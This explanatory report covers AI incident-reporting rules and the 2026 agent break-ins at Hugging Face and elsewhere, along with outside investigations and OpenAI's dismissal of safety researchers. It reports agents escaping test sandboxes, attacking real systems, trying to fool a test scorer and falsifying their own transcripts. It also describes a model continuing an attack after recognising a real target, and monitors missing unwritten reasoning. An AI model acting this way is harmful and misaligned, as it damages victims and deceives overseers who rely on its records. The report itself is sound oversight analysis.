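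Justin Boitano of Nvidia compared the software that surrounds an AI agent, and can see everything the agent does, to a flight recorder. The comparison confuses accident investigation with voluntary reporting. Official investigators use flight recorders after accidents, and airlines can't refuse to cooperate with them. NASA's system relies on people volunteering their own accounts, mostly of events that never became accidents. AI needs both, but SAFE's members would have no investigator with the power to demand a company's records.

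The comparison with aviation has other problems. Pilots report their own mistakes and gain some protection from punishment by doing so. Under SAFE, the duty to report falls mainly on companies, so an engineer's close call may never be reported outside the company if her managers prefer silence. No regulator has promised companies anything in return for reporting.

Anonymity is also harder to provide. Thousands of pilots might have been flying on a given night, but only a few companies could have been testing an unreleased model with advanced hacking skills. Readers could often guess which company had written a report even if SAFE removed its name.

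Aviation reports are also of little use to people who want to cause crashes, so NASA can let anyone search its database. But a description of how an agent got past its controls might help an attacker, or a later model that reads it, do the same. SAFE would therefore need to restrict some of its reports.

Finally, airlines that fly the same aircraft can make the same repair, but Krell noted that AI agents' failures are often behavioural and vary from one run to the next, so there may be no patch to install. A developer that learns of another company's failure may have to look for the same tendency in a different model, and may miss it.

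### Legal duties to report incidents

As of November 2026, no US federal law clearly required developers to report when their agents broke out, according to Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*. Some states and the EU have their own rules:

| Place | Who reports | Deadline | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Frontier developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The Office of Emergency Services, or for imminent danger a suitable authority such as the police |
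| New York, from January 2027 | Frontier developers | 72 hours | The state |
| Illinois, from January 2027 | Frontier developers | 72 hours | The state |
| European Union | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office |

The three states use almost the same narrow definition of an incident, and no breakout had clearly met it. California's officials said even the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fell below their threshold.

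In the EU, OpenAI did report that attack, but the AI Office judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. It isn't clear that OpenAI had to report it. The law defines a serious incident as one involving death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. The European Commission has said the definition includes cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding.

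A report to an authority may never reach the public. California's law exempts incident reports from public records requests and provides for an anonymised yearly summary from 2027. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that EU rules don't require developers to share lessons routinely across the industry, nor do they require an independent investigation. So even if one company reports a weakness as the law requires, a competitor with the same weakness could remain unaware of it.

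GovAI wants the law to cover near misses as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. The Forum warns that broad reporting duties would give regulators too many trivial reports and discourage voluntary sharing. The Forum's members are the companies that would have to report, so they have an interest in a narrow definition of what must be reported, but the concern about volume is reasonable. Regulators could ask for a full report on serious incidents and only a brief standard form, or a quarterly count, for near misses. GovAI also proposes trials of a safe harbor for early, candid reports, which would ease some of the companies' fears about liability.

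The federal government has begun asking AI developers for incident reports without a law requiring them. In October 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a working group on advanced AI, told developers that they must disclose incidents immediately and called this a national security duty. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that the announcement included no way to monitor compliance and no penalties for failing to report. NIST, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, then published voluntary practices for companies that train and test agents, including ways to share incidents and near misses with the three agencies.

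Their guidance defines a control incident as an agent's significant uninstructed action that compromises the limits its operator has set. The definition excludes actions that an attacker primarily caused, for example by hiding instructions in a document the agent reads. This is close to the difference between an accident and misuse, and it could help officials decide how widely to share a report. If an agent went to a live website because a test page had failed, officials would have no attacker's method to conceal and could share most of the report, unless it also revealed how to get around the company's controls.

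The effect of a reporting deadline also depends on when it starts running. Hoefer describes a model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. Police complained of a delay of roughly two months, but most of it came before Anthropic knew about the incident. A rule requiring a report within 72 hours of discovery would have saved at most a few days. It would also slightly favor companies that don't look hard for incidents, so the law needs to require monitoring too.

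Companies and governments also disagree about how much a company should know before it reports. In October, Singapore asked the main AI firms to share incident details immediately, after OpenAI took weeks to tell Australia about a breach of a government health portal. OpenAI agreed to alert those affected once it was confident an incident had occurred, but did not commit to a deadline, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency*. Its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, said some people wanted a deep analysis first and others wanted to know at once. A company can satisfy both by sending a short warning within days and the analysis later, much as SAFE proposes. That would also address the Forum's objection that some deadlines are set as if the company had already found the root cause.

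Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that would require the largest developers to report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report certain imminent risks. The law firm Baker Botts warns in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that the bill would override some state laws on incident reporting. A single national rule would be simpler, but if its threshold were as high as California's, most of the incidents of 2026 would still have gone unreported.

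### Public threat reports

Some companies also publish what they learn about attackers. In September 2026 Anthropic released a long report on how people had tried to use Claude for cyberattacks, influence operations, surveillance, biology and weapons. The company said it had disrupted every operation in the report.

In one case, someone asked for help with a grant application to study chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. Much research of this kind is legitimate, but the institution named in the application made Anthropic more suspicious. Combs notes in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks* that Anthropic did not elaborate on the institution. Naming it could have defamed innocent scientists or warned guilty ones. But without the name, readers can't judge whether Anthropic was right, and other developers can't check whether the same people have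 accounts with them. A confidential channel should carry this kind of detail.

A public report reaches people outside the Forum, including small developers, universities and legislators, and can show them what kinds of misuse to prepare for. But the company chooses which cases to include, and one critic complained on X that Anthropic's claims could not be verified. An outside reviewer could help by checking a random sample of published and omitted cases against the company's records.

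A report like this also includes only the operations that Anthropic found, not those it missed, so a high success rate against them is not very reassuring. Two companies could estimate how many they missed by comparing their lists in private. Suppose one has found 40 hostile operations and the other 30, with 12 on both lists. The second company found 12 of the first company's 40, or 30%. If it finds 30% of all operations, its 30 suggest a total of about 100. Together the companies know of 58, so both have missed about 42. This assumes that the attackers use both companies' models and that the companies detect them independently. If both rely on similar methods, they will tend to miss the same operations and the true total will be higher. Even so, the estimate would be worth publishing, and no company can produce it alone.

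### Sharing intelligence with the US government

In the chikungunya case, a government might have known much more about the institution than Anthropic did. President Trump's AI Action Plan of 2025 called for an information sharing and analysis center for AI, partly to deal with distillation. Other industries have similar centers, where companies exchange warnings about cyberattacks. These centers mostly handle unclassified information, so they can't easily tell a developer what intelligence agencies know about a weapons program.

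In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center to fill this gap. Intelligence agencies would tell developers with security clearances how hostile groups try to acquire dangerous materials and skills, and developers would tell the agencies about suspicious use of their models. The center would prioritize chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Hersman argues that biology needs such a channel more than cybersecurity does, because real attacks are rare and companies have few examples to learn from.

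She uses the government's order to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June as evidence. Officials and Anthropic had no shared set of facts and improvised the rules. A permanent center might have let both sides examine the jailbreak before the government acted. It would not necessarily have prevented the dispute, because they also disagreed about how much risk was acceptable.

The center would have serious drawbacks. Outside scientists could not check conclusions that rested on classified evidence, and small developers might struggle to get security clearances for their staff. The center would also send information about private users to intelligence agencies. A biologist whose harmless questions looked suspicious might lose her account and never learn why. Hersman wants strong protections for civil liberties, and these should probably include an independent body that can review and correct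 reports about users.

### What rival countries could tell each other

In September 2026 the US and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*, argues that neither government yet has a reliable supply of information to send. The US has no federal reporting law, and the accord that leading companies signed with the White House that month sets no deadlines for telling regulators. China has more power over its companies but divides AI oversight among several agencies. Many of its best technical experts work at research institutes that can't demand access to companies' models or logs.

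The governments also have reasons to hold back. An incident report may reveal how capable a country's models are or how weak its safeguards are. US companies accuse Chinese developers of copying their models, and China has threatened countermeasures if the US tries to constrain its AI industry. Misuse would be especially difficult to report, since each side may suspect the other of being behind it.

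Sharing could start with what *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) calls "areas of mutual interest", in which developers would benefit from sharing their work even with competitors. The paper compares this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but cooperate on safety information and standards. It followed a meeting in Singapore in April 2025, where more than 100 experts from 11 countries, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, met to agree on priorities for safety research.

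The examples include risk thresholds, evaluation methods, risk management standards, and ways to verify what a system does. A threshold sets how dangerous a model may become before its developer has to act. Publishing it doesn't show anyone how to build such a model, and a rival gains little from it. Sharing evaluations requires more care. Two countries could agree on how to measure whether a model can escape its controls but keep the test questions private, as MLCommons did with its jailbreaks. Song and colleagues also want evaluation materials to stay secure.

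They also claim that no company or country benefits when AI causes an incident. This is a little too hopeful, because a company may win customers after a rival's accident, and a government may enjoy a rival's embarrassment. The claim is more convincing for accidents that can cross borders. If an American agent started attacking Chinese hospitals without anyone's instruction, both governments would want it to stop, and the US would also want China to know that it had not ordered the attack.

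A short first message could cover when the agent got out, which systems it was attacking, how to recognise its traffic and whether its developer had shut it down. China's defenders could act on this without learning how the developer had trained the model or which safeguard had failed. But to send the message in time, the US government would first have to hear from the developer.

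## How companies disclosed the 2026 break-ins by their AI agents

A developer can't warn a victim or a government until it knows what its own agents have done. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, in an environment designed to keep them off the internet. The attack was an accident, since nobody had told the agents to target Hugging Face, but Hugging Face had good reason to suspect misuse.

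### How OpenAI found out

The main intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. By then, it had worked out that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but not which model the system used. It had closed the weaknesses that let the attacker in, reported the attack to law enforcement, and advised users to replace their access tokens, which they could do without knowing who the attacker was.

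OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, an internal alert on 19 July led its staff to investigate one of their own tests. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had collected, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, called this his favourite detail of the incident. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July that its test was connected to the attack, and told the public on 21 July.

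OpenAI had missed earlier chances to notice the problem. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and getting internet access it wasn't supposed to have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a hacking test, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken control of an internal system. OpenAI took the system offline, made repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, four days before the main intrusion began.

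OpenAI admitted that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

OpenAI was right to publish this history. Like the disabled brake at Uber, the 27 June decision is embarrassing for the company but useful to other developers. A developer that knew only about the technical flaws might fix its software but still leave an on-call engineer to decide alone whether to continue a test.

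### What the outside investigators could see

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let three outsiders investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They worked in OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. In their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they wrote that they took no payment, although OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

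The investigators received about 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work. The transcripts included the raw chain of thought, which OpenAI hides from its customers. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for more data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves.

The investigators also couldn't run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI had shut it down and said that its own researchers had lost access too. Shutting it down was a sensible way to contain the danger, but it prevented the investigators from testing whether the model would still misbehave if they changed the instructions or the task. OpenAI kept the model's weights in restricted storage, so somebody could still run such experiments in a properly isolated environment.

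The team relied on OpenAI's own records, which may have been incomplete. OpenAI first gave the team about 80 transcripts that it had selected, then about 200 more. During the second visit, the team drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the team could trace only three of those to agents in the transcripts.

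With only fifteen messages, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 48%. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and traced 25% of them, which narrows the range to roughly 20% to 30%. The search had probably missed a few matches. The investigators had therefore seen only a minority of the activity they were supposed to explain. OpenAI invited them back and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search rule that the investigators knew. They estimated that they now had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

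The extra data changed the findings. The team learned only on its third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. A company could easily hide a discovery like this by handing over a favourable selection of documents, without altering any. Other reviewers should copy the check, although the message board data also came from OpenAI, which had copied it after agents gained control of the system that stored it. Wijk and colleagues thought agents probably hadn't altered much of the data, but couldn't rule this out.

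The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, even though about 5% of the agents involved in the attack ran on that model. It made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. The investigators found no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them but weren't confident they would have noticed. Having a rival developer's model analyse a sample of the transcripts would have been a useful check, if OpenAI had been willing to allow it.

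### What OpenAI left out of the investigation and the report

The investigators answered seven questions about the models and their behaviour. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations. The seventh, which OpenAI requested, was whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour.

None of the seven was about OpenAI's own conduct. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation and its planned repairs. It also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The official period began on 26 June, but nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July. The warnings in May and the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July fell outside this period.

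A narrow investigation was easier to finish in a month, while OpenAI was still working out what had happened. But the questions it excluded are at least as important for preventing another accident as the ones it covered. The only available explanation of why OpenAI let the test continue on 27 June comes from OpenAI itself.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. The investigators sent OpenAI a draft after each visit, and it replied with redactions and comments that led to changes in structure, emphasis and tone. The private version of the report contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' chain of thought, but OpenAI allowed only 30, so the investigators had to paraphrase the rest. OpenAI also removed details of how it had trained and used the research model.

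The investigators marked many of the cuts and usually gave the reason, which was nearly always intellectual property. They also said that OpenAI had removed nothing else that was important to their conclusions. This is more informative than the single explanation Anthropic gave for all its cuts in 2025.

Wijk and colleagues also knew that a report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and they admitted that this influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions. They stood by their claims, and they deserve credit for telling readers. But an official accident investigator with a legal right to the evidence wouldn't face this pressure, because they wouldn't need a company's invitation.

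OpenAI also read the investigators' report before publication and used their work in its own, but the investigators didn't see OpenAI's report until it came out, so they had no chance to correct it first. Both reports came out on 26 August. OpenAI's was 37 pages long and the investigators' was 91 (Fortune, 2026).

### What the investigators added

In its first public account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its models had broken into Hugging Face to get the solutions to their test. Fortune (2026) gave the same explanation a week later. But Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Many were already confident that nobody could complete their tasks in the intended way. They had good reason to be, since the test's creators estimated that this was true of 30% to 40% of the target programs.

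Another developer would respond differently to each explanation. If agents are trying to steal answers, the developer should store the answers more securely. If they are trying to fool a scorer because their task is impossible, securing the answers won't help much, and the developer needs to remove impossible tasks and keep agents away from the scoring system.

The investigators also found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), people had previously believed that only one or two agents were involved. OpenAI deserves some credit too, for having revealed the message board at a security conference on 5 August.

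At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained false records of what an agent had done. The known examples were small and obvious tests, and the false records seemed meant to deceive the scorer, not people. But developers rely on these records to find out what their agents did, so they now have a good reason to keep a second record that agents can't access.

OpenAI's first account was wrong or incomplete on these points, but it was still useful because other companies learned from it, within a day of the discovery, that their own tests might not be sealed. But people tend to keep believing the first explanation they hear, so a company that publishes quickly should separate what it has confirmed from what it is guessing about its models' motives. OpenAI called its findings preliminary, yet also wrote that "all evidence" supported its explanation.

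### How long victims waited to hear

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar cases. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Neither Anthropic nor its testing partner, Irregular, had known that the models had internet access. Anthropic published the results on 30 July as *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

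These cases and two others had very different delays:

| Case | Event | Developer identified it | Victim told | Developer's public account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic and three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July, except one it had not yet reached | 30 July |
| OpenAI and the Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | — | 10 September | — |
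| Google's test | May | — | — | September, after press reports |

Anthropic acted fairly quickly once it knew about its agents' break-ins, although it waited from Friday to Monday to tell the victims. But the earliest break-ins had gone unnoticed for at least twelve weeks, and neither of the two organisations Anthropic had contacted by 30 July had detected anything. In the most serious case, the model had taken passwords and other credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data, and the victim had no reason to change the passwords during those twelve weeks.

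OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare portal 84 days after its agents accessed it. That gap doesn't show how much of the delay came before OpenAI noticed the access. On 28 July OpenAI wrote that its models had also used exposed credentials to enter a few accounts on other services, and that it would keep notifying the owners directly. If it already knew about the portal then, it waited at least another 44 days to tell the government. If it didn't know, its review was too slow or too narrow. These failures need different remedies, so a company should publish both the date it discovered an incident and the date it told the victim.

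Google's confirmation is the least reassuring because it came only after journalists had reported on the test. Outsiders can't tell whether Google would have disclosed the test otherwise.

Hugging Face's own monitoring made the biggest difference in its case. The company had begun to contain the attack before OpenAI contacted it, so its users got advice four days before OpenAI knew what had happened. The organisations in Anthropic's cases had no such warning and depended entirely on Anthropic to tell them.

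### What other developers and defenders gained

Anthropic's review is the best evidence that publication helped. Anthropic wrote that it began the review because of OpenAI's disclosure, and it found all three cases within a day. Nothing suggests that it was about to find them otherwise, though it might have eventually. A private warning through the Frontier Model Forum might also have prompted the review, but it wouldn't necessarily have reached the companies that build tests for developers or the businesses that run AI agents.

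Those businesses used the public accounts. By 27 July security leaders had produced the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) for companies with their own AI agents. Hugging Face published a more detailed timeline the same day, and the security company Elastic matched the stages in that timeline to warning rules that customers could switch on. Elastic's post shows how publishing the order of events can help defenders, but it doesn't prove that the rules would have stopped the attack, since Elastic sells the product that uses them.

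Hugging Face also disclosed that safeguards against misuse had blocked its requests when it tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, because the logs were full of real attack commands. It instead used GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on its own computers. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to Trusted Access for Cyber, its scheme for vetted security users. Developers could let companies like Hugging Face complete the checks before an attack, since they can't wait long for approval during an emergency.

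### What attackers may have gained

The public accounts described real attacks, so they may also have helped attackers. Hugging Face fixed its own weaknesses before it announced the attack. OpenAI reported the flaws in its third-party software to the vendor and helped test the patches. These steps should have reduced the danger, but other companies use the same software, and some may not have installed the patches before OpenAI published its full report.

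OpenAI also predicted that attackers would copy the way the agents worked together, and no update can remove that idea. On 16 July, before OpenAI published anything, Hugging Face had already described an attack by a swarm of AI agents, so OpenAI's later reports added mostly detail. In the earlier formula, *p* was already high for the idea and lower for the specific methods. OpenAI could have published the dates, the missed warnings and the lessons, which would have given developers most of the benefit, and shared the exact methods only with defenders.

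Models can learn from publications too, so Anthropic left the weaknesses in its monitoring out of its public risk report. The agents in OpenAI's test had read a public paper about the test and wrongly concluded that the scorer would check how they had reached their answers, so they tried to falsify their transcripts.

Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts for another reason, to protect the affected organisations, but promised to publish one with light redactions. The organisations' names would add little for most readers and could help someone look for remaining weaknesses. Even so, the transcripts matter for judging Anthropic's claim that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. One of its models, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that it had reached a real company's systems and continued attacking. Anthropic said the model took the company to be part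 of the exercise, and readers need to see the model's reasoning to judge that explanation.

Anthropic therefore planned a review by METR, which would have access to all the transcripts and some ability to run the models. This would let METR do more than it could at OpenAI, where it never got to test the main model. About a month later, Anthropic still described the review as planned.

### The pledges to embed outside evaluators

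According to The Decoder, METR called on companies after the attack to log their agents' misbehaviour systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious cases, or at least review the companies' findings. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to go further and embed outside evaluators in their companies.

An evaluator already working inside a company could avoid several of the problems the investigators had at OpenAI. The investigators reached their agreement nine days after OpenAI had connected its agents to the attack, and by then the company had shut down the research model. An evaluator there on 20 July could have asked OpenAI to save particular records or plan a safe experiment. An evaluator there on 27 June could have questioned the decision to let the test continue, but only if OpenAI let evaluators see its security alerts. Someone who tests finished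 models before release would probably never have heard about that alert.

Embedding outsiders also creates a security risk. At the end of August, METR (2026) disclosed security incidents of its own. In one, somebody stole a key to METR's account for publicly available models. METR also found that some sensitive model output had been accessible in principle, though it believed the attackers had not seen it. These incidents are a good reason for a company to have evaluators work on its own computers, as Wijk and colleagues did, rather than send them copies of its records.

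A permanent desk won't make the evaluators much more independent than the Hugging Face investigators were if OpenAI can still decide which questions they answer and remove any non-public information from their reports. They should be able to choose which incidents to examine and publish their conclusions over OpenAI's objections, while the company keeps the right to remove specific secrets. They will also depend on employees willing to point out problems, so OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October is relevant to its pledge.

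It is unclear how much of these pledges either company had carried out by December 2026. Each company could settle this without revealing anything useful to attackers by publishing its evaluators' names, when they started, what kinds of records they can see and how many of their requests it has refused.

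## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026

Outside evaluators need employees to explain a company's records to them. During the Hugging Face investigation, METR's main technical contact at OpenAI was Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher. OpenAI dismissed him and his colleagues Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026, saying they had mishandled sensitive information.

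Korbak and Balesni had led a 2025 paper arguing that developers should preserve their ability to read a model's chain of thought. Wang had signed an open letter that summer calling for slower AI development. All three dispute OpenAI's explanation and believe the company punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outsiders.

### The search for a leak

The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September the news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused". Within weeks the company was investigating who was behind the leak.

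Balesni says the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three outsiders who had examined the Hugging Face attack, as the suspected leaker. OpenAI's security staff asked Korbak, Balesni and Wang to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of them had set their messages with Greenblatt on the app Signal to disappear. A week later OpenAI called the three researchers into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

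Greenblatt had drafted a proposal for companies to avoid models that reason for longer while writing down fewer of their steps. Balesni helped write a similar proposal inside OpenAI and shared it with Greenblatt. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets first. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, posted on 8 October, the researchers also say he took care "to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Greenblatt denies leaking anything confidential to The Information, and the three say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI.

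### What each side says

The researchers say OpenAI gave them different reasons for dismissing them, none in writing. Hindustan Times and KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported their accounts, which come from interviews, statements and posts.

| Researcher | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | Researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, and his use of "unsanctioned channels" | Talking to METR was his job |
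| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared OpenAI's intellectual property |
| Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access, opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it |

OpenAI replied on 9 October that it had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" and that the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" (The Indian Express, 2026). It also told NPR that the three had violated its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

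A spokeswoman said that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the executive's email in itself. Wang's case is the hardest to understand from outside because OpenAI has not explained what she did wrong with that access.

Korbak's and OpenAI's accounts could both be partly true. A company could dismiss someone for sending a safety evaluator information through the wrong channel and sincerely say it had not dismissed him for raising concerns. His colleagues might still conclude that helping evaluators is dangerous.

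OpenAI has not published the investigation's findings, the rules it says the researchers broke, or a description of the information they allegedly mishandled. The researchers have published their letter but, as far as is publicly known, not their messages to Greenblatt or the version of the proposal that Balesni sent him. Without these, outsiders can't tell whether Balesni removed enough from the proposal before sending it.

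The blogger Mowshowitz writes that most people outside OpenAI who discussed the case believed the researchers, given the company's record. The researchers' claims are specific enough for OpenAI to contradict, which counts somewhat in their favour. OpenAI's silence is weaker evidence for their account, because employers often keep the reasons for dismissals private even when those reasons are good.

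It would help to know how OpenAI treated other employees. Its investigators questioned others besides the three it dismissed, and Korbak calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" throughout Silicon Valley. If colleagues who broke the same rules kept their jobs, OpenAI would need to explain why. An independent lawyer could read the file and, without revealing a model's design, report publicly whether the three had shared anything confidential, whether the recipients had permission to see it, and whether OpenAI had treated similar cases alike.

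### The precedents from 2024

OpenAI had dismissed two other researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Both had worked on its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people. It was not clear what they were accused of leaking, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*.

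According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, Aschenbrenner later said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He also claimed that OpenAI had used the document as a pretext because he had taken security concerns to its board. Less is publicly known about Izmailov's case.

In both years, the dispute was partly about what a researcher may show to outsiders whose advice he wants. But OpenAI had brought METR in and assigned Korbak to work with it, so exchanging some information was part of his job. Aschenbrenner also says OpenAI told him exactly which action he was fired for. Mowshowitz thinks this made the company look worse and may have affected how it handled the 2026 dismissals. If OpenAI did learn to give fewer reasons, it protected its reputation in a way that harmed its employees, who can't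 avoid a mistake that nobody has described to them.

A separate dispute in 2024 concerned OpenAI's exit agreements, which barred departing employees from criticising the company. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped these terms after they became public in May. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left in April, said he gave up equity so he could criticise the company, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. He later told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on staff trying to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence. He also said OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish.

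Dismissals mainly discourage the remaining employees from speaking, unlike exit agreements, which can silence those who leave. Korbak, Balesni and Wang criticised OpenAI publicly within about a week, but Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise concerns. He has a stake in the dispute, and frightened employees are unlikely to confirm his account publicly.

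### Information that is both secret and relevant to safety

OpenAI has good reasons to protect the designs of its models, including a real risk of theft. The Free Press Journal reports that, a few weeks before the dismissals, police arrested a man for allegedly bugging sensitive meetings at OpenAI. Evaluators can also lose secrets, as METR's security incidents in August showed.

There was also a safety reason to keep Astra's design private. Pachocki worried about starting a race to build models that nobody can monitor. In Bostrom's terms, this would be an idea hazard, because just learning that such a design works might encourage other companies to try it.

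But an evaluator may need to know about the same design. If a model does much of its reasoning without writing it down, a monitor that reads the written reasoning may miss a dangerous plan. Secrecy could therefore slow the spread of such models but also make it harder to tell how dangerous the existing ones are.

Employees can sometimes describe the effects of a model's design without revealing the design itself. Suppose OpenAI plants 100 acts of sabotage in the work of each of two models, and its monitor catches 90 in the old model's work but only 60 in the new model's. An employee could give an evaluator these figures without telling a competitor how to build either model. The evaluator would know that monitoring had become less reliable, but not whether a better monitor could fix the problem or the new design made it unavoidable. To find out, she would have to ask about the design, and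 the employee would need to know whether he was allowed to answer.

### Rules an employee could follow in advance

The researchers asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety groups, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". Unclear rules are riskiest for the staff who talk to evaluators most. If each message has a 0.5% chance of breaking a rule the sender doesn't know about, independently of the others, someone who sends 20 messages a year has about a 10% chance of at least one violation. A main contact who sends 400 has about an 87% chance, and would commit two violations on average, even if he is just as careful. A company that dismissed people for repeated violations without asking how many messages they had sent would tend to lose its evaluators' best contacts.

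Two weeks after the dismissals, Anthropic adopted a clearer rule when it gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Under this rule, Anthropic staff should share information with METR unless it falls into an excluded category. These categories include customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

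Under a rule like this, employees can share most things without asking. But Anthropic excluded architecture, the subject that most worried Korbak and Balesni, because of the high risk of leaks. Anthropic could let a few METR employees study the relevant parts of a design on its own computers and publish only their conclusion about monitoring.

A complete policy would also need to settle:

- which evaluators may receive each kind of information, and through which channel
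- who decides doubtful cases, how quickly, and where they record the decision
- how the company treats an honest mistake, as opposed to a deliberate leak
- who hears an appeal if it accuses an employee of breaking the rules

Under such a policy, Balesni would have had written permission naming Greenblatt, the proposal and the channel. Investigators could then have compared the document he sent with the one OpenAI had approved. The channel would need to keep its messages. Disappearing messages protect a secret if somebody later steals the phone, but they also destroy evidence that could clear the sender.

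OpenAI published some rules of its own on 16 November, when it announced pilot assessments by four organisations. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes a protocol for discussions with employees. METR was one of the four organisations, so the researchers' fear that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR had not come true.

The new terms still limit private conversations. OpenAI approves in advance which employees may talk to Apollo Research, another of the four. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

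With an approved list, employees know whether they may talk. But an employee worried about a decision by her own manager can't discuss it with Apollo without OpenAI finding out, and after the October dismissals she may keep quiet. METR had proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, which would suit her better.

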